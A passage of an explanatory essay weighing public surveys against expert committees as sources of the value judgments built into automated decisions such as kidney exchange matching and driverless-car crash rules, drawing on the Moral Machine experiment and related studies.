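# Experts or the public: whose moral judgments should guide automated decisions, and how experts can correct the result

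## The question, and a kidney exchange that raises it

Automated decision systems are computer programs that score, rank or match cases by rule, often where people once decided each case. Some divide scarce donor organs among patients, some estimate whether a defendant is safe to release on bail, and chatbots answer questions on which people disagree. All of them contain value judgments about what ought to count or what matters more, which facts alone do not settle. A blood test can show whether a donor's kidney suits a patient, but somebody has to judge whether a parent of small children should come before a patient of the same age who has none. Researchers disagree about whether such judgments should come from a representative sample of the public, specialists such as doctors and policy makers, or both.

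Kidney exchange illustrates the problem. A patient with kidney failure may have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney that the patient's body would reject. Two such pairs can trade, so that each donor gives to the other's patient. A national pool holds far more possible combinations of trades than a person could search, so exchanges in several countries use software, which needs rules about which patients to favour.

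### Where values enter

*Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026) is the policy of NHSBT, the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom. Under this policy, a program searches the national pool four times a year and compares the possible sets of trades by five criteria in strict order. The first four concern the number of transplants and the shape of the exchanges, with a preference for two-way over three-way trades. The fifth, a match score, is used only if sets are still tied. A patient earns 50 points for each earlier quarterly search they took part in, up to 50 for having antibodies against many donors, up to 15 for a close tissue match, and 3 if the two donors are less than 20 years apart in age.

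In Britain, the Kidney Advisory Group chose these features when it wrote the policy on NHSBT's behalf. They include waiting time but not whether the patient has children, so being a parent does not affect the score. The group also chose the weights, which make one more quarterly search without a transplant count for over three times as much as the best possible tissue match. And it set hard constraints, which are conditions that every outcome must meet whatever the scores or preferences add up to. For example, a kidney from a donor who gives to a stranger never goes to a recipient 30 or more years older than the donor. Part of the group's reasoning is no doubt medical, since doctors can estimate how much longer a well-matched kidney will last, but how those extra years compare with another three months on dialysis is not a medical question.

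Automated decisions can reflect values that nobody deliberately chose. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, pairs of imaginary kidney patients to choose between. When two patients differed only in how many relatives depended on them, most human respondents chose the one with more dependents. GPT-4o tended to do the same, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer. It seems very unlikely that anybody at either company had decided how its model should weigh dependents. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well answer differently.

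### Who could supply them, and when

The candidates fall into five groups that are easy to confuse. The lay public consists of people with no professional training in the field of the decision. Stakeholders, such as patients, donors and hospital staff, have a direct interest in the outcome. Domain experts, such as transplant doctors, know the field professionally. Health policy makers usually know it too, but they also hold an office and have to answer for the rule they adopt. Ethicists study moral questions for a living, so they are the obvious candidates for moral expertise. Philosophers dispute whether anyone has such expertise, meaning the ability to judge moral questions better than most people.

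One person can belong to several groups. A transplant surgeon is both a domain expert and a stakeholder, and a patient on dialysis is usually a lay person with a great deal at stake. Not every group wants to make all the moral judgments, either. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research in which kidney doctors seemed to put patients' health first and to prefer that policy makers deal with societal concerns.

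The work also divides into stages. Elicitation means collecting people's moral judgments, usually by asking them to choose between described cases. Aggregation turns many people's judgments into one ranking, score or rule. Moderation is a change that experts make to the inputs or the result of an aggregation before it becomes the rule. A doctor who departs from the finished system's output for a single patient is making an override, which is different from moderation. A proposal to let the public decide therefore needs to specify which parts of the work the public would do. The public might name the features and leave the weights to doctors, weigh features that doctors have picked, or name and weigh the features itself before a committee removes part of the result.

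### A hundred people name the features

In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) elicited moral judgments, aggregated them, and built the result into software that matches kidney donors with patients. The team included computer scientists and a philosopher, and it took the moral judgments from lay people.

They start from the usual mathematical model of an exchange, a graph in which each point is a patient and his or her donor. An arrow runs from one pair to another when the first pair's donor could give to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows is a possible trade. Surgeons carry out all the transplants in a loop at the same time, so that no donor can back out once his own patient has a kidney. For that reason, exchanges allow only short loops of two, three or four pairs. A trade can also be a chain, which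 starts when a donor with no patient of her own gives to a stranger, whose donor gives to the next patient. A solution is any set of loops and chains in which no pair appears twice.

Several solutions are often equally good. Suppose the pool holds three pairs. In the first, the patient has blood type A and the donor has type B. In the other two, the types are reversed. The first pair can trade with either of the others but not both, so one type-B patient goes without a kidney. Either trade yields two transplants, so if the program only counts transplants, details of the software determine which type-B patient gets the kidney. Freedman and colleagues wanted a considered judgment to decide this instead.

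To find out which features such a judgment should use, the researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about the kidney waiting list, imagined a country writing a new allocation policy, and named four patient attributes that the policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and discarded attributes that the American system already used, such as medical compatibility. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something not to consider. The counts were 53 and 5 for health that people see as within a patient's control, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for other health problems unrelated to the kidneys. Far fewer answers favored considering dependents (18, with 5 against) or a criminal record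 (9, with 4 against). Most participants did not find race acceptable as a consideration. The researchers kept the top three categories.

These counts measure what came to mind rather than what people approve of. The researchers point out that perhaps 30 participants would have accepted criminal record if asked about it directly. They had also given age as an example in the instructions, which probably raised its count. The study dropped dependents, although more than three times as many answers favoured the feature as opposed it. When Keswani and colleagues later interviewed 20 lay Americans and raised further features by name, 12 gave reasons for counting dependents. Some of the others thought it unfair to people without children. Twenty interviews prove little about the country, but they suggest that an open question undercounts this feature. The original researchers also chose to stop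 at three categories, so specialists made some of the decisions even in a study designed to ask the public.

### 289 people choose between patients

The researchers next gave each of the three features two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 Mechanical Turk workers saw all 28 pairs in random order and chose which patient in each pair should receive a single kidney. Half of the workers saw each pair with the two patients' positions on the screen reversed. This method, called pairwise elicitation, is attractive because participants only have to choose between two patients, without putting a number on the worth of a life.

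The table gives the share of its comparisons that each profile won, and the score that the researchers then computed from the 8,092 choices.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Share preferred | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
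| 30 | frequent | cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The top and bottom rows are unsurprising, but the middle rows show that participants gave more weight to drinking than to cancer. Among both young and old patients, they favored those with a history of cancer over those who drank heavily. The choices alone don't show whether participants blamed the drinkers or expected them to ruin the new kidney. In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, some participants used past habits to predict how a patient would look after the organ, and others used them to hold the patient responsible for being ill. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to correct the result, because a doctor can check a prediction about future drinking but not a verdict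 of blame.

### How choices become a score

The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that treats every comparison as a contest. Each option i has a positive number p_i, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Equal numbers give each side an even chance, and an option with three times its rival's number wins three contests in four.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fitting with three patients, a, b and c, and 100 choices for each pair. Patient a beats b 63 times and c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. Only ratios matter, so p_a can be set at 1. The first result alone gives 0.63 = 1 / (1 + p_b), so p_b = 0.587. The second alone gives p_c = 0.389. But those values imply that b beats c with probability 0.587 / (0.587 + 0.389), or about 0.60, rather than the 0.58 observed in the survey. Two free numbers cannot reproduce these three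 results exactly, so the fit spreads the error across all three. The fitted values are p_b = 0.57 and p_c = 0.40, which imply probabilities of about 0.64, 0.71 and 0.59 instead of 0.63, 0.72 and 0.58.

The same formula turns the scores in the table's last column back into predictions. The best-liked profile has a score of 1 and the runner-up 0.236, so the predicted probability that a randomly chosen participant would pick the former over the latter is 1 / 1.236, or about 81%. The first score is more than four times the second, but this ratio reflects how reliably people agree on the order, not how much more important it is to save the first patient. If every participant thought one patient very slightly more deserving than another, the gap between the two scores would still be enormous. The third simulation described below tests how much this problem matters.

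Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object to asking people to choose between patients. They argue that this confuses the means of an allocation policy with its ends, because people ultimately care about results such as deaths on the waiting list and cannot work out which choices between individuals would produce them. They instead asked 26 members of academic communities to compare overall outcomes of a national heart transplant policy, described by six measures that the researchers had chosen with clinicians' help. After about 40 questions each, participants on average gave 0.37 of the total weight to years of life gained per donor heart, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, and about 0.1 to transplant rates for each of two disadvantaged groups. A program can then look for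 the policy that does best by those weights.

The objection is a good one where the public cannot foresee what a rule will do. But a participant who puts a large weight on years of life gained has probably moved hearts from older patients to younger ones without looking at either. Someone who would balk at choosing between two such patients is never asked to do it. The American transplant authorities have used a third kind of question, in an exercise open to anyone, for a points system now in use for lungs. As Zilberstein and colleagues describe it, participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance from the donor, and say which matters more when all else is equal. All three kinds of question are pairwise, but the same person's answers to them might not agree.

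### The scores only break ties

Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among solutions with the maximum number of transplants. Their program runs twice. In the first run, every transplant is worth 1, and the program finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q. In the second run, each transplant is worth the score of the patient who receives it, and the program finds the highest total among solutions with at least Q transplants. A patient with a higher score can therefore displace one with a lower score, but only if the number of transplants doesn't fall. If the choice is between a three-way trade and a two-way trade that would save a higher-scoring patient, the program chooses the three-way trade, however large the difference in scores.

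The researchers thought it wrong to let the survey answers decide whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another, because the survey never asked about that. This is careful, but it leaves the people who wrote the program to make a large value judgment, that more transplants always come first. Not every exchange shares that judgment. *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points* (Woodbury and Stewart, 2015) described an American exchange whose program gave every match 100 points, added 200 for a match with no mismatches on the main tissue types, and looked for the highest total. A two-way trade with one such match (400 points) would beat a three-way trade with none (300), even though it meant one transplant fewer.

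### What the scores did in simulation

The researchers simulated an exchange day by day for five years, with pairs arriving and leaving and half of all planned transplants falling through, as many do in practice. They ran the simulation 20 times each with the standard program and the adapted one. Both matched about 61.7% of all pairs. The standard program matched every profile at about that rate, while the adapted one matched the best-liked profile nearly twice as often as the least-liked. Since the total hardly changed, more matches for young and healthy patients meant fewer for old and ill ones.

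The change affected almost exclusively pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. A patient with type O can take a kidney only from a type-O donor, and a donor with type AB can give only to a type-AB patient. These pairs compete for few openings, and the scores were often used to break ties among them. The two programs matched all other pairs at roughly equal rates, because most of those patients would find a kidney under either program.

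The third simulation replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on). The results barely changed, so the size of the gaps between scores matters little, at least for a program that uses them only to break ties. In effect, the 289 participants supplied a ranking of eight kinds of patient. An expert who wanted to change the results much would have to change that ranking, not just the scores.

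### The researchers' own doubts

Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their numbers. A real exchange would need to distinguish more than two ages. Mechanical Turk workers may not resemble the general population, and moral judgments vary within one person as well as between people. Leaving race out of the descriptions keeps it from affecting the scores directly, but subtler bias can still affect them. John Dickerson, one of the team, said in The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?* that he did not think any of them were advocating "fully crowdsourcing" the allocation of organs.

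They complain that committees currently set the weights, often in an opaque and ad hoc way, and cite the report by Woodbury and Stewart as evidence. But "ad hoc" is a harsh description of the process in that report. The committee's working group surveyed 1,350 transplant professionals and received 543 responses. It took advice from computer scientists, and analysts re-ran 136 past searches under 24 point tables before the proposal went out for two months of public comment. The new points took effect in October 2019, according to *An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program*. Simulations like these can show how many hard-to-match patients a point table would help, but not whether having once donated an organ should be worth 150 points, a figure the proposal carried over from the old table.

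So the researchers want domain experts to help decide which patient characteristics count, and they say a real scheme would also need to involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. Whoever makes the judgments should also be able to ask an expert about the prognosis for someone with skin cancer in remission. The 289 participants could not do this, and some may have given the cancer patients lower priority because they thought the disease was deadlier than it is. A doctor could correct that mistake without making a value judgment.

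In a footnote, however, they say they are unsure what mix of stakeholders would be best, because medical training does not seem especially helpful for judging how important it is that a patient has dependents, such as small children. A kidney specialist knows far more than a Mechanical Turk worker about what five drinks a day do to a transplant, but it is hard to say what more the specialist knows about whether a father of two should come before a childless man.

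## The case for asking a representative public

If medical training doesn't help anyone judge how much a patient's children should count, the obvious alternative is to ask the public. Supporters of this approach mostly argue that the people who bear the risks of a decision should have a say in it, and that experts may not judge any better, though they rarely claim that the public is wise.

### Reasons to ask

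Everyone who walks along a road takes on some of the risk that driverless cars create, even if they never ride in one. Taxpayers fund transplant services, and any of them could one day need a kidney. It seems wrong to divide risks and benefits among people without hearing from them. There is also a practical reason to ask the public. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The Moral Machine experiment* that any agreement among ethicists on how a car should act when it cannot save everyone would be useless if citizens rejected it and stayed away from the cars.

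The practical version assumes that people will buy a car if they approve of its principles, but an earlier survey by members of the same group suggests otherwise. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) reports that 76% of participants in that survey wanted cars to save the most lives in an unavoidable crash. But on a scale from 1 to 100, participants rated their willingness to buy a car that protected them and their families at 50, and a car that would sacrifice them at 19. A manufacturer therefore learns little about which cars will sell by asking people which principles are right.

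A better argument is that experts cannot know what the public's interest is without asking. The Moral Machine team makes this argument in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*. Even a well-trained, well-meaning committee can be wrong about what people want. The usual ways of finding out have gaps. Telephone polls reach only people who answer, and seldom uncover their reasons. When an American agency invites comments on a draft rule, as the kidney exchange did for its new points, most of the people who respond were already following the subject and can read technical language.

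There is also a democratic reason to ask the public. Citizens have some reason to accept a law they dislike if they helped make it. Savulescu and colleagues hold that a policy's legitimacy depends on the public having a role in shaping it, and that while a policy is still under discussion, a match with public preferences counts in its favour.

They also argue that moral theory offers no neutral alternative. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total good, would divert it. Some deontologists, who hold that certain acts are wrong whatever their results, would not. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, which gives each of the six people an even chance of survival. All three can claim to treat people as equals. Someone has to choose a theory before a programmer can use it,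 and officials may well choose the theory, or the ethicist, that already agrees with them. Many theories also rest partly on intuitions about particular cases. A policy drawn from such a theory would then depend on the intuitions of a few philosophers whose lives and backgrounds may be unusual, which Savulescu and colleagues call "the tyranny of the unusual few."

This last argument weakens the experts' claim much more than it supports the public's. Disagreement among philosophers doesn't make anyone else reliable. A survey isn't neutral either, because a rule that follows most people's answers sides with some moral views against others.

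### Forty million choices

The Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues opened in June 2016, is the largest attempt to ask the public how machines should make moral decisions. It showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters including executives, homeless people, babies and pets.

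The scenarios varied nine attributes. Six described the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. These attributes combine into about 26 million possible dilemmas, and a visitor saw 13 of them in a session. The published analysis covers 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

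The researchers measured each preference as the probability that visitors spared characters with an attribute minus the probability that they spared characters with the opposite one, averaged over everything else that varied. For age the difference was 0.49. Since one of the two groups had to die, visitors spared the young roughly three times in four. They also strongly preferred humans to animals and more lives to fewer. Their preferences for women, the fit and people of high status were weaker but clear. They only slightly preferred pedestrians to passengers.

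The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a group of mostly Latin American countries. Anyone who wants to program the public's view on age therefore has to decide first which population to survey.

The respondents were not a representative sample of any country. They chose to visit a website that had gone viral, and the researchers describe them as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who take an interest in driverless cars. Only 130 of the 233 places had at least 100 respondents, while one had 448,125. About 493,000 visitors answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed the direction of a preference. This makes it more likely that a representative sample would agree on the directions, but people who would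 never visit such a site might still answer differently.

### What the researchers claim for it

Awad and colleagues mostly claim less than their critics suppose. They say that policy makers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want, and that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy. They call the three strongest preferences building blocks for discussion. A German ethics commission had ruled out any distinction by age, and the researchers didn't say that it had to change its mind. They warned that officials who take this position will have to explain it, and will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

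In the later Behavioral Scientist article, the team is even more cautious. It opposes handing the public's answers to engineers and proposes using them to inform experts who are writing recommendations. Where experts cannot agree, public preferences might break the tie, which is roughly how the kidney program used its scores.

But near the end of the original article, the researchers also express a larger ambition. They look forward to communities deciding what is right and ensuring that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences." By then, Awad had also worked on a system that could do something like this. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.3 million of the website's comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build a program that chooses between outcomes on the voters' behalf. Critics therefore had some basis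 for seeing a proposal to let a website write the law, though it would be unfair to describe the whole project that way.

### Harris's objection

The bioethicist John Harris thinks the project fails from the start. On his reading in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the researchers find out what "public morality" prefers, then use the result to claim popular acceptance and to persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. He takes them to presume that public agreement makes it morally permissible to program cars that kill people outside the vehicle to protect those inside. Harris rejects every step of this argument. As Savulescu and colleagues report, he calls the experiment "useless", the word Awad and colleagues had used for ethical work that citizens reject.

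The case depends mostly on the claim that public agreement justifies a decision. A survey can establish what people prefer, but showing that their preference is right takes a further argument. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a related point about a study that used Moral Machine answers to assign a utility to each kind of character. Utilitarianism does not show that a car maximising this utility acts ethically, because utilitarians want to maximise something valuable in itself, such as happiness, while the fitted numbers only measure what respondents preferred.

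Against anyone who wants to program the answers directly, Harris's objection succeeds.

The argument is weaker against the position Awad and colleagues state most often, because they deny that public agreement settles the matter. Its last step also fits the data badly, because visitors slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

Harris's own work also gives a reason not to discard the answers. Savulescu (2025) recounts in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* that Harris proposed the "fair innings argument", on which health resources should go towards giving everyone a reasonable span of life, then about 70 years. This seems to put a child ahead of an 80-year-old, as most Moral Machine visitors did. Harris could reply that the argument justifies this priority and that the number of people who agree adds no support. Savulescu and colleagues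 hold instead that an intuition can support a moral view unless someone traces it to prejudice or bias, and that it gains support if people in different cultures share it.

### Prejudice, and questions that invite it

Shared intuitions have often been terrible. Savulescu and colleagues point out that beliefs in the subordination of women and the superiority of white people were once widespread, and in some cases almost universal. Smaller trolley studies have found that many people put compatriots before foreigners, and that some discriminate by race, class or disability. The Moral Machine included no questions about ethnicity or religion, but it did include social status, and visitors favoured executives over homeless people. The preference for high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. A car that followed such preferences would give the poorest people a worse chance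 of surviving a crash.

Experts share this problem. Philosophers' answers to moral dilemmas also shift with the wording, and *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* warns that automatic deference to supposed ethics experts can entrench prejudice too. Lay people can also reject a prejudice themselves, as most participants in the kidney study did with race. The objection does, however, rule out using anyone's judgments unfiltered.

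Filtering is difficult with only a record of clicks. *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* separates studies of what the public values from studies of how people arrive at their moral judgments. The Moral Machine is mainly a study of what the public values. As with the heavy drinkers in the kidney survey, we can't tell the reason from the choice alone. A visitor who spared the executive may have despised the homeless man or thought that more people depended on the executive.

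Some of the apparent prejudice may come from how the question was asked. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the forced choice between two groups had produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* describes the reply from Awad and colleagues, who used data from another part of their website, where visitors could set a slider for each attribute, with equal treatment in the middle. Clear preferences remained for humans, for more lives, for the young and for the law-abiding. Preferences based on sex, fitness and social status did not clearly remain, so the most troubling preferences were also the least robust. The four that remained still call for some caution, because each slider started at the position implied by the visitor's earlier choices,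 and people tend to stay close to such starting positions.

### How a minority loses

Even an unprejudiced public would contain minorities, and the method of combining people's values affects how often they get their way. Noothigattu and colleagues represented each person's values as a list of weights, one per feature, and averaged the lists. Their program multiplies each of an outcome's features by its average weight, adds the results to get a score, and chooses the outcome with the higher score. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) works out how this averaging affects a minority whose members all agree with one another and face an equally united majority.

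Suppose a transplant service compares patients on youth and time spent waiting, measured so that both vary by similar amounts. Seventy per cent of people care only about youth, giving them weights of (1, 0), and the other 30% care only about waiting, giving them weights of (0, 1). The two groups disagree whenever the younger patient has waited less. Under the average weights, (0.7, 0.3), the patient who has waited longer wins such a dispute only if the difference in waiting is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the difference in youth. If the differences between patients are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority gets its preferred outcome in about 26% of disputes, which is less than its 30% share of the population.

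The general formula treats each list of weights as an arrow. With θ_A for the majority's arrow, θ_D for the minority's and θ_C for the average, the minority's share of disputes is

angle between θ_C and θ_A / angle between θ_D and θ_A.

In the example, the groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart and the average lies 23.2 degrees from the majority's, so the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26%, of the disputes. Its share shrinks as the conflict grows. At 150 degrees, the groups disagree about five out of six pairs of patients, and the same 30% minority wins only about 13% of the disputes. The minority's arrow now points largely against the majority's, so it mostly shortens the average instead of turning it, and the length of the average doesn't affect who wins.

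These figures assume that everyone answers honestly. In the example, the majority could do better by pretending that a long wait should count against a patient and reporting weights of about (0.90, −0.43). Seventy per cent of −0.43 is −0.30, which cancels the minority's contribution of 0.30 and leaves a rule based only on youth. The minority cannot improve on this by lying in turn. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a stable point, where neither could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed, there may be no stable point.

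Visitors to a website have little reason to plan their answers like this, but an organised lobby might if it knew that the answers would set national policy. Replacing the average with a majority vote on each case, or with the median weight for each feature, would give the 30% nothing even if everyone were honest. Using the weights of one person picked at random gives a minority a proportionate chance and gives nobody a reason to lie, but the outcome depends heavily on luck. Doctors who averaged their own weights would have the same problem, so the result is an objection to averaging more than to asking the public.

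If bearing the risk gives people a claim to be heard, however, those who bear more of it should have extra influence, which a representative sample does not give them. Dialysis patients have far more at stake in kidney allocation than most people, but they would be a tiny part of such a sample. A group of 1% whose weights were at a right angle to everyone else's would win about 0.6% of disputes.

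### Authority without expertise

The political philosopher David Estlund argues that even if a committee of experts would judge better than any sample of the public, that alone would not give it the authority to decide. A dietician may know exactly what her neighbour should eat without having any right to give him orders. In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Sean Donahue argues on a different ground that rule by the knowledgeable, even a system run by AI, would deny a people the chance to achieve something moral together.

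Estlund argues that expertise alone does not give anyone authority, but this is not enough to justify relying on surveys, since forty million survey responses have no authority of their own either. Citizens can also exercise authority by electing people who appoint experts, and Savulescu and colleagues accept that laws without public support can be legitimate if elected representatives made them.

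*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. The first of its five objections is that the demand rests on weak grounds. This seems plausible for British kidney allocation. NHSBT answers through ministers to an elected parliament, so its policy already has some democratic backing, and it isn't obvious that a survey would add much. But voters influence that policy only very indirectly, and hardly anyone has ever voted on the value of a tissue match. The case for asking the public directly is much stronger when a carmaker or chatbot company writes its own rules before any legislature has acted, because those rules lack even this indirect backing.

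*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) argues that eight common arguments against democratizing AI look plausible at first but rest on misconceptions. The disagreement about authority, at least, is narrower than the titles suggest, because one can agree both with Estlund that experts need authorisation from the people they govern and with Himmelreich that those people need not take part in every decision.

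### What the answers are for

How serious the objections are depends on why people collect the judgments. *‘Why Do You Ask?’* (2025), an article about bioethicists who consult the public, distinguishes four purposes: spotting issues, shaping messages so that people follow a policy and society stays stable, getting guidance on what is morally right, and making the procedure fair.

Harris's objection and the objection from prejudice both concern moral guidance, so they hardly affect issue spotting. Issue spotting doesn't require a representative sample or a count of responses. One thoughtful participant in the kidney study would have been enough to bring up dependents.

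An official who wants to shape a message needs an accurate picture of what people think, however prejudiced they are. A self-selected sample and forced choices are therefore serious faults, but it hardly matters whether the preferences are right. Officials can also use this kind of consultation to sell a decision they have already made.

The majority problem does the most harm when the public is consulted to make the procedure fair. People who lose under a rule have more reason to accept it if they had a real chance of changing it, so a 30% minority that wins 13% of its disputes could fairly complain. Ignorance is less of a problem for a fair procedure than for moral guidance, because a participant who is wrong about the medical facts has as much claim to a hearing as anyone else.

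## The case for leaving it to domain experts

Supporters of expert control point out that a transplant doctor is much less likely than a survey respondent to make mistakes like overestimating how deadly a skin cancer in remission is. They add that professionals know which conflicts come up in practice, answer to courts and regulators, and can rule out discrimination that a majority would accept.

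### Facts that change the judgment

Even people who want to consult the public accept part of this argument. The Moral Machine team wrote in Behavioral Scientist that many moral decisions require understanding complicated facts, such as how a health policy will affect the economy. Regulators are employed to learn these facts, and most citizens don't have the time.

Moral decisions in a hospital can depend on a large number of facts. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental program that advises on moral dilemmas about treatment. The program uses 20 details of each case, including how likely a treatment is to lengthen the patient's life, how it would affect the quality of that life, and how well a relative knows the wishes of a patient who can no longer decide. The team considered training the program on surveys of the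 public, but concluded that a broad survey could not convey so much detail. The kidney survey gave only three details of each patient.

Specialists also tend to know where a simple rule will fail. The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a set of rules for driverless cars with the reasoning behind them, gives people priority over property in any unavoidable accident. The commission knew that sparing property sometimes protects more people, since hitting a road tanker may cause an oil spill and damage to the power grid could black out a city. It kept the rule because engineers could build it and it promised to prevent the most harm in most cases. A member of the public might well have picked the same rule, but would have been less likely to see its flaws.

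But this argument favours whoever knows the relevant fact, and that is not always the professional. Meier and colleagues note that people who have never lived with a disability often underestimate how good life with it can be, and that clinical assessments of a patient's health often differ from the patient's own. A kidney specialist can say how many years a transplant is likely to add, but a patient on dialysis knows more about what life is like without one.

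### Professionals have to answer for the result

Nobody can hold a survey respondent responsible for a bad rule, but doctors belong to a profession with a code of ethics, and courts can strike down rules that officials adopt on expert advice. The German commission had to work within such limits. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground, because this would treat the innocent people on board as mere instruments. The commission acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute the ruling, but held that lawmakers should respect it.

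Elected politicians then took responsibility for the commission's work. Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet adopted an action plan to implement the results. The rules later served as a basis for Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving.

Courts and constitutions also give experts a reason to protect people whom a majority would protect last. The commission prohibited any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable accident, although most Moral Machine visitors had spared the young. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, defended the rule in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. He said that human dignity is inviolable, so nobody may program a car to hit a man with a walking frame when in doubt.

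Experts who can exclude prejudiced views can also exclude views that are not prejudiced. The commission's rule excludes contempt for the old, but it also excludes the fair innings argument, which gives priority to the young because they have had less of their lives. When experts publish a rule, others can at least see it and challenge it.

### Doctors who help to set priorities

Expert control takes several forms. Some experts set weights in committees, such as the British Kidney Advisory Group, and others advise decision-makers. In publicly funded health systems, doctors are the main technical advisers on how to divide money between services, although a politician or board usually makes the final decision. For *The values and ethical commitments of doctors engaging in macroallocation*, Gallagher, Little and Hooker (2018) interviewed 20 Australian doctors who had done this work, for about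 an hour each.

Many of these committee doctors saw themselves as protectors of public money, though commentators often assume that such doctors care only about their duty to individual patients while everyone else thinks about the total good. They thought that a doctor paid by the taxpayer had a duty to help improve the system, and they looked down on colleagues who complained without taking part. The doctors also valued equity, and many had spent years seeking money for neglected or stigmatised patients. They valued moderation in argument and had great faith in data. Several were dismayed at how often somebody with a good story and no figures won the debate, though some admitted that a well-chosen patient story had helped them too.

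The interviews also contain good evidence for the objection that experts have interests of their own. Thirteen of the 20 interviewees had advised the state government on funding for their own specialty. One doctor said that a committee member has to stop acting as a patient's advocate and act for society instead. The same doctor recalled a process that was supposed to rely on evidence instead of advocacy, and said their main motive had been to speak up for patients of their own specialty, "the poor cousin." Those patients may well have deserved more money, but a committee cannot give extra weight to every specialty whose doctors think it is neglected.

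The doctors replied that committees discipline members who push their own cause, and that some of those members leave or are forced out. They also saw their advice as something for others to judge, and one was content with a decision he or she disagreed with if the process had been fair. These answers are reasonable when the committee includes many specialties and someone independent decides. They are weaker when officials have little choice but to rely on the doctors, and most of the doctors were confident that officials would come to agree with them once given the right information.

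Another objection is that people with technical skill need not be skilled at questions of value. Gallagher and colleagues found that the doctors cared about justice but did not know the formal principles for dividing scarce resources, and seemed unaware that some of these principles cannot be reconciled. For example, a committee that always helps the sickest first will sometimes produce less health overall than one that helps whoever benefits most. Someone who has never noticed this conflict can choose between the principles without realising it. The doctors also did not mention appeals against decisions or participation by citizens and patients, both of which standard frameworks for fair rationing require.

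The accountability argument is stronger for treating patients than for setting priorities, because doctors' duties are much clearer in treatment. The Australian Medical Association's code encourages doctors to help the people who allocate resources and to press for fair and transparent allocation. Gallagher and colleagues complain that such codes are vague about what this work involves, and doctors cannot be held to a standard that a code does not state.

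Twenty interviews can't show how doctors on committees actually behave. Half the interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, all had chosen to do policy work, and they were describing their motives to an interviewer who had done policy work herself. A few said they were unsure of those motives.

### Fourteen experts and a crash

The German commission wrote rules instead of setting weights, and most of its members were not engineers. Lütge (2017), in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving*, writes that few if any countries had produced a broad ethics code for automated cars before regulating them. The transport minister appointed 14 members. Udo Di Fabio, a former Constitutional Court judge, led the group. It included philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists, a Catholic bishop, the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations, and executives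 from Daimler and Volkswagen. They heard outside specialists, rode in experimental cars, and published 20 rules in June 2017.

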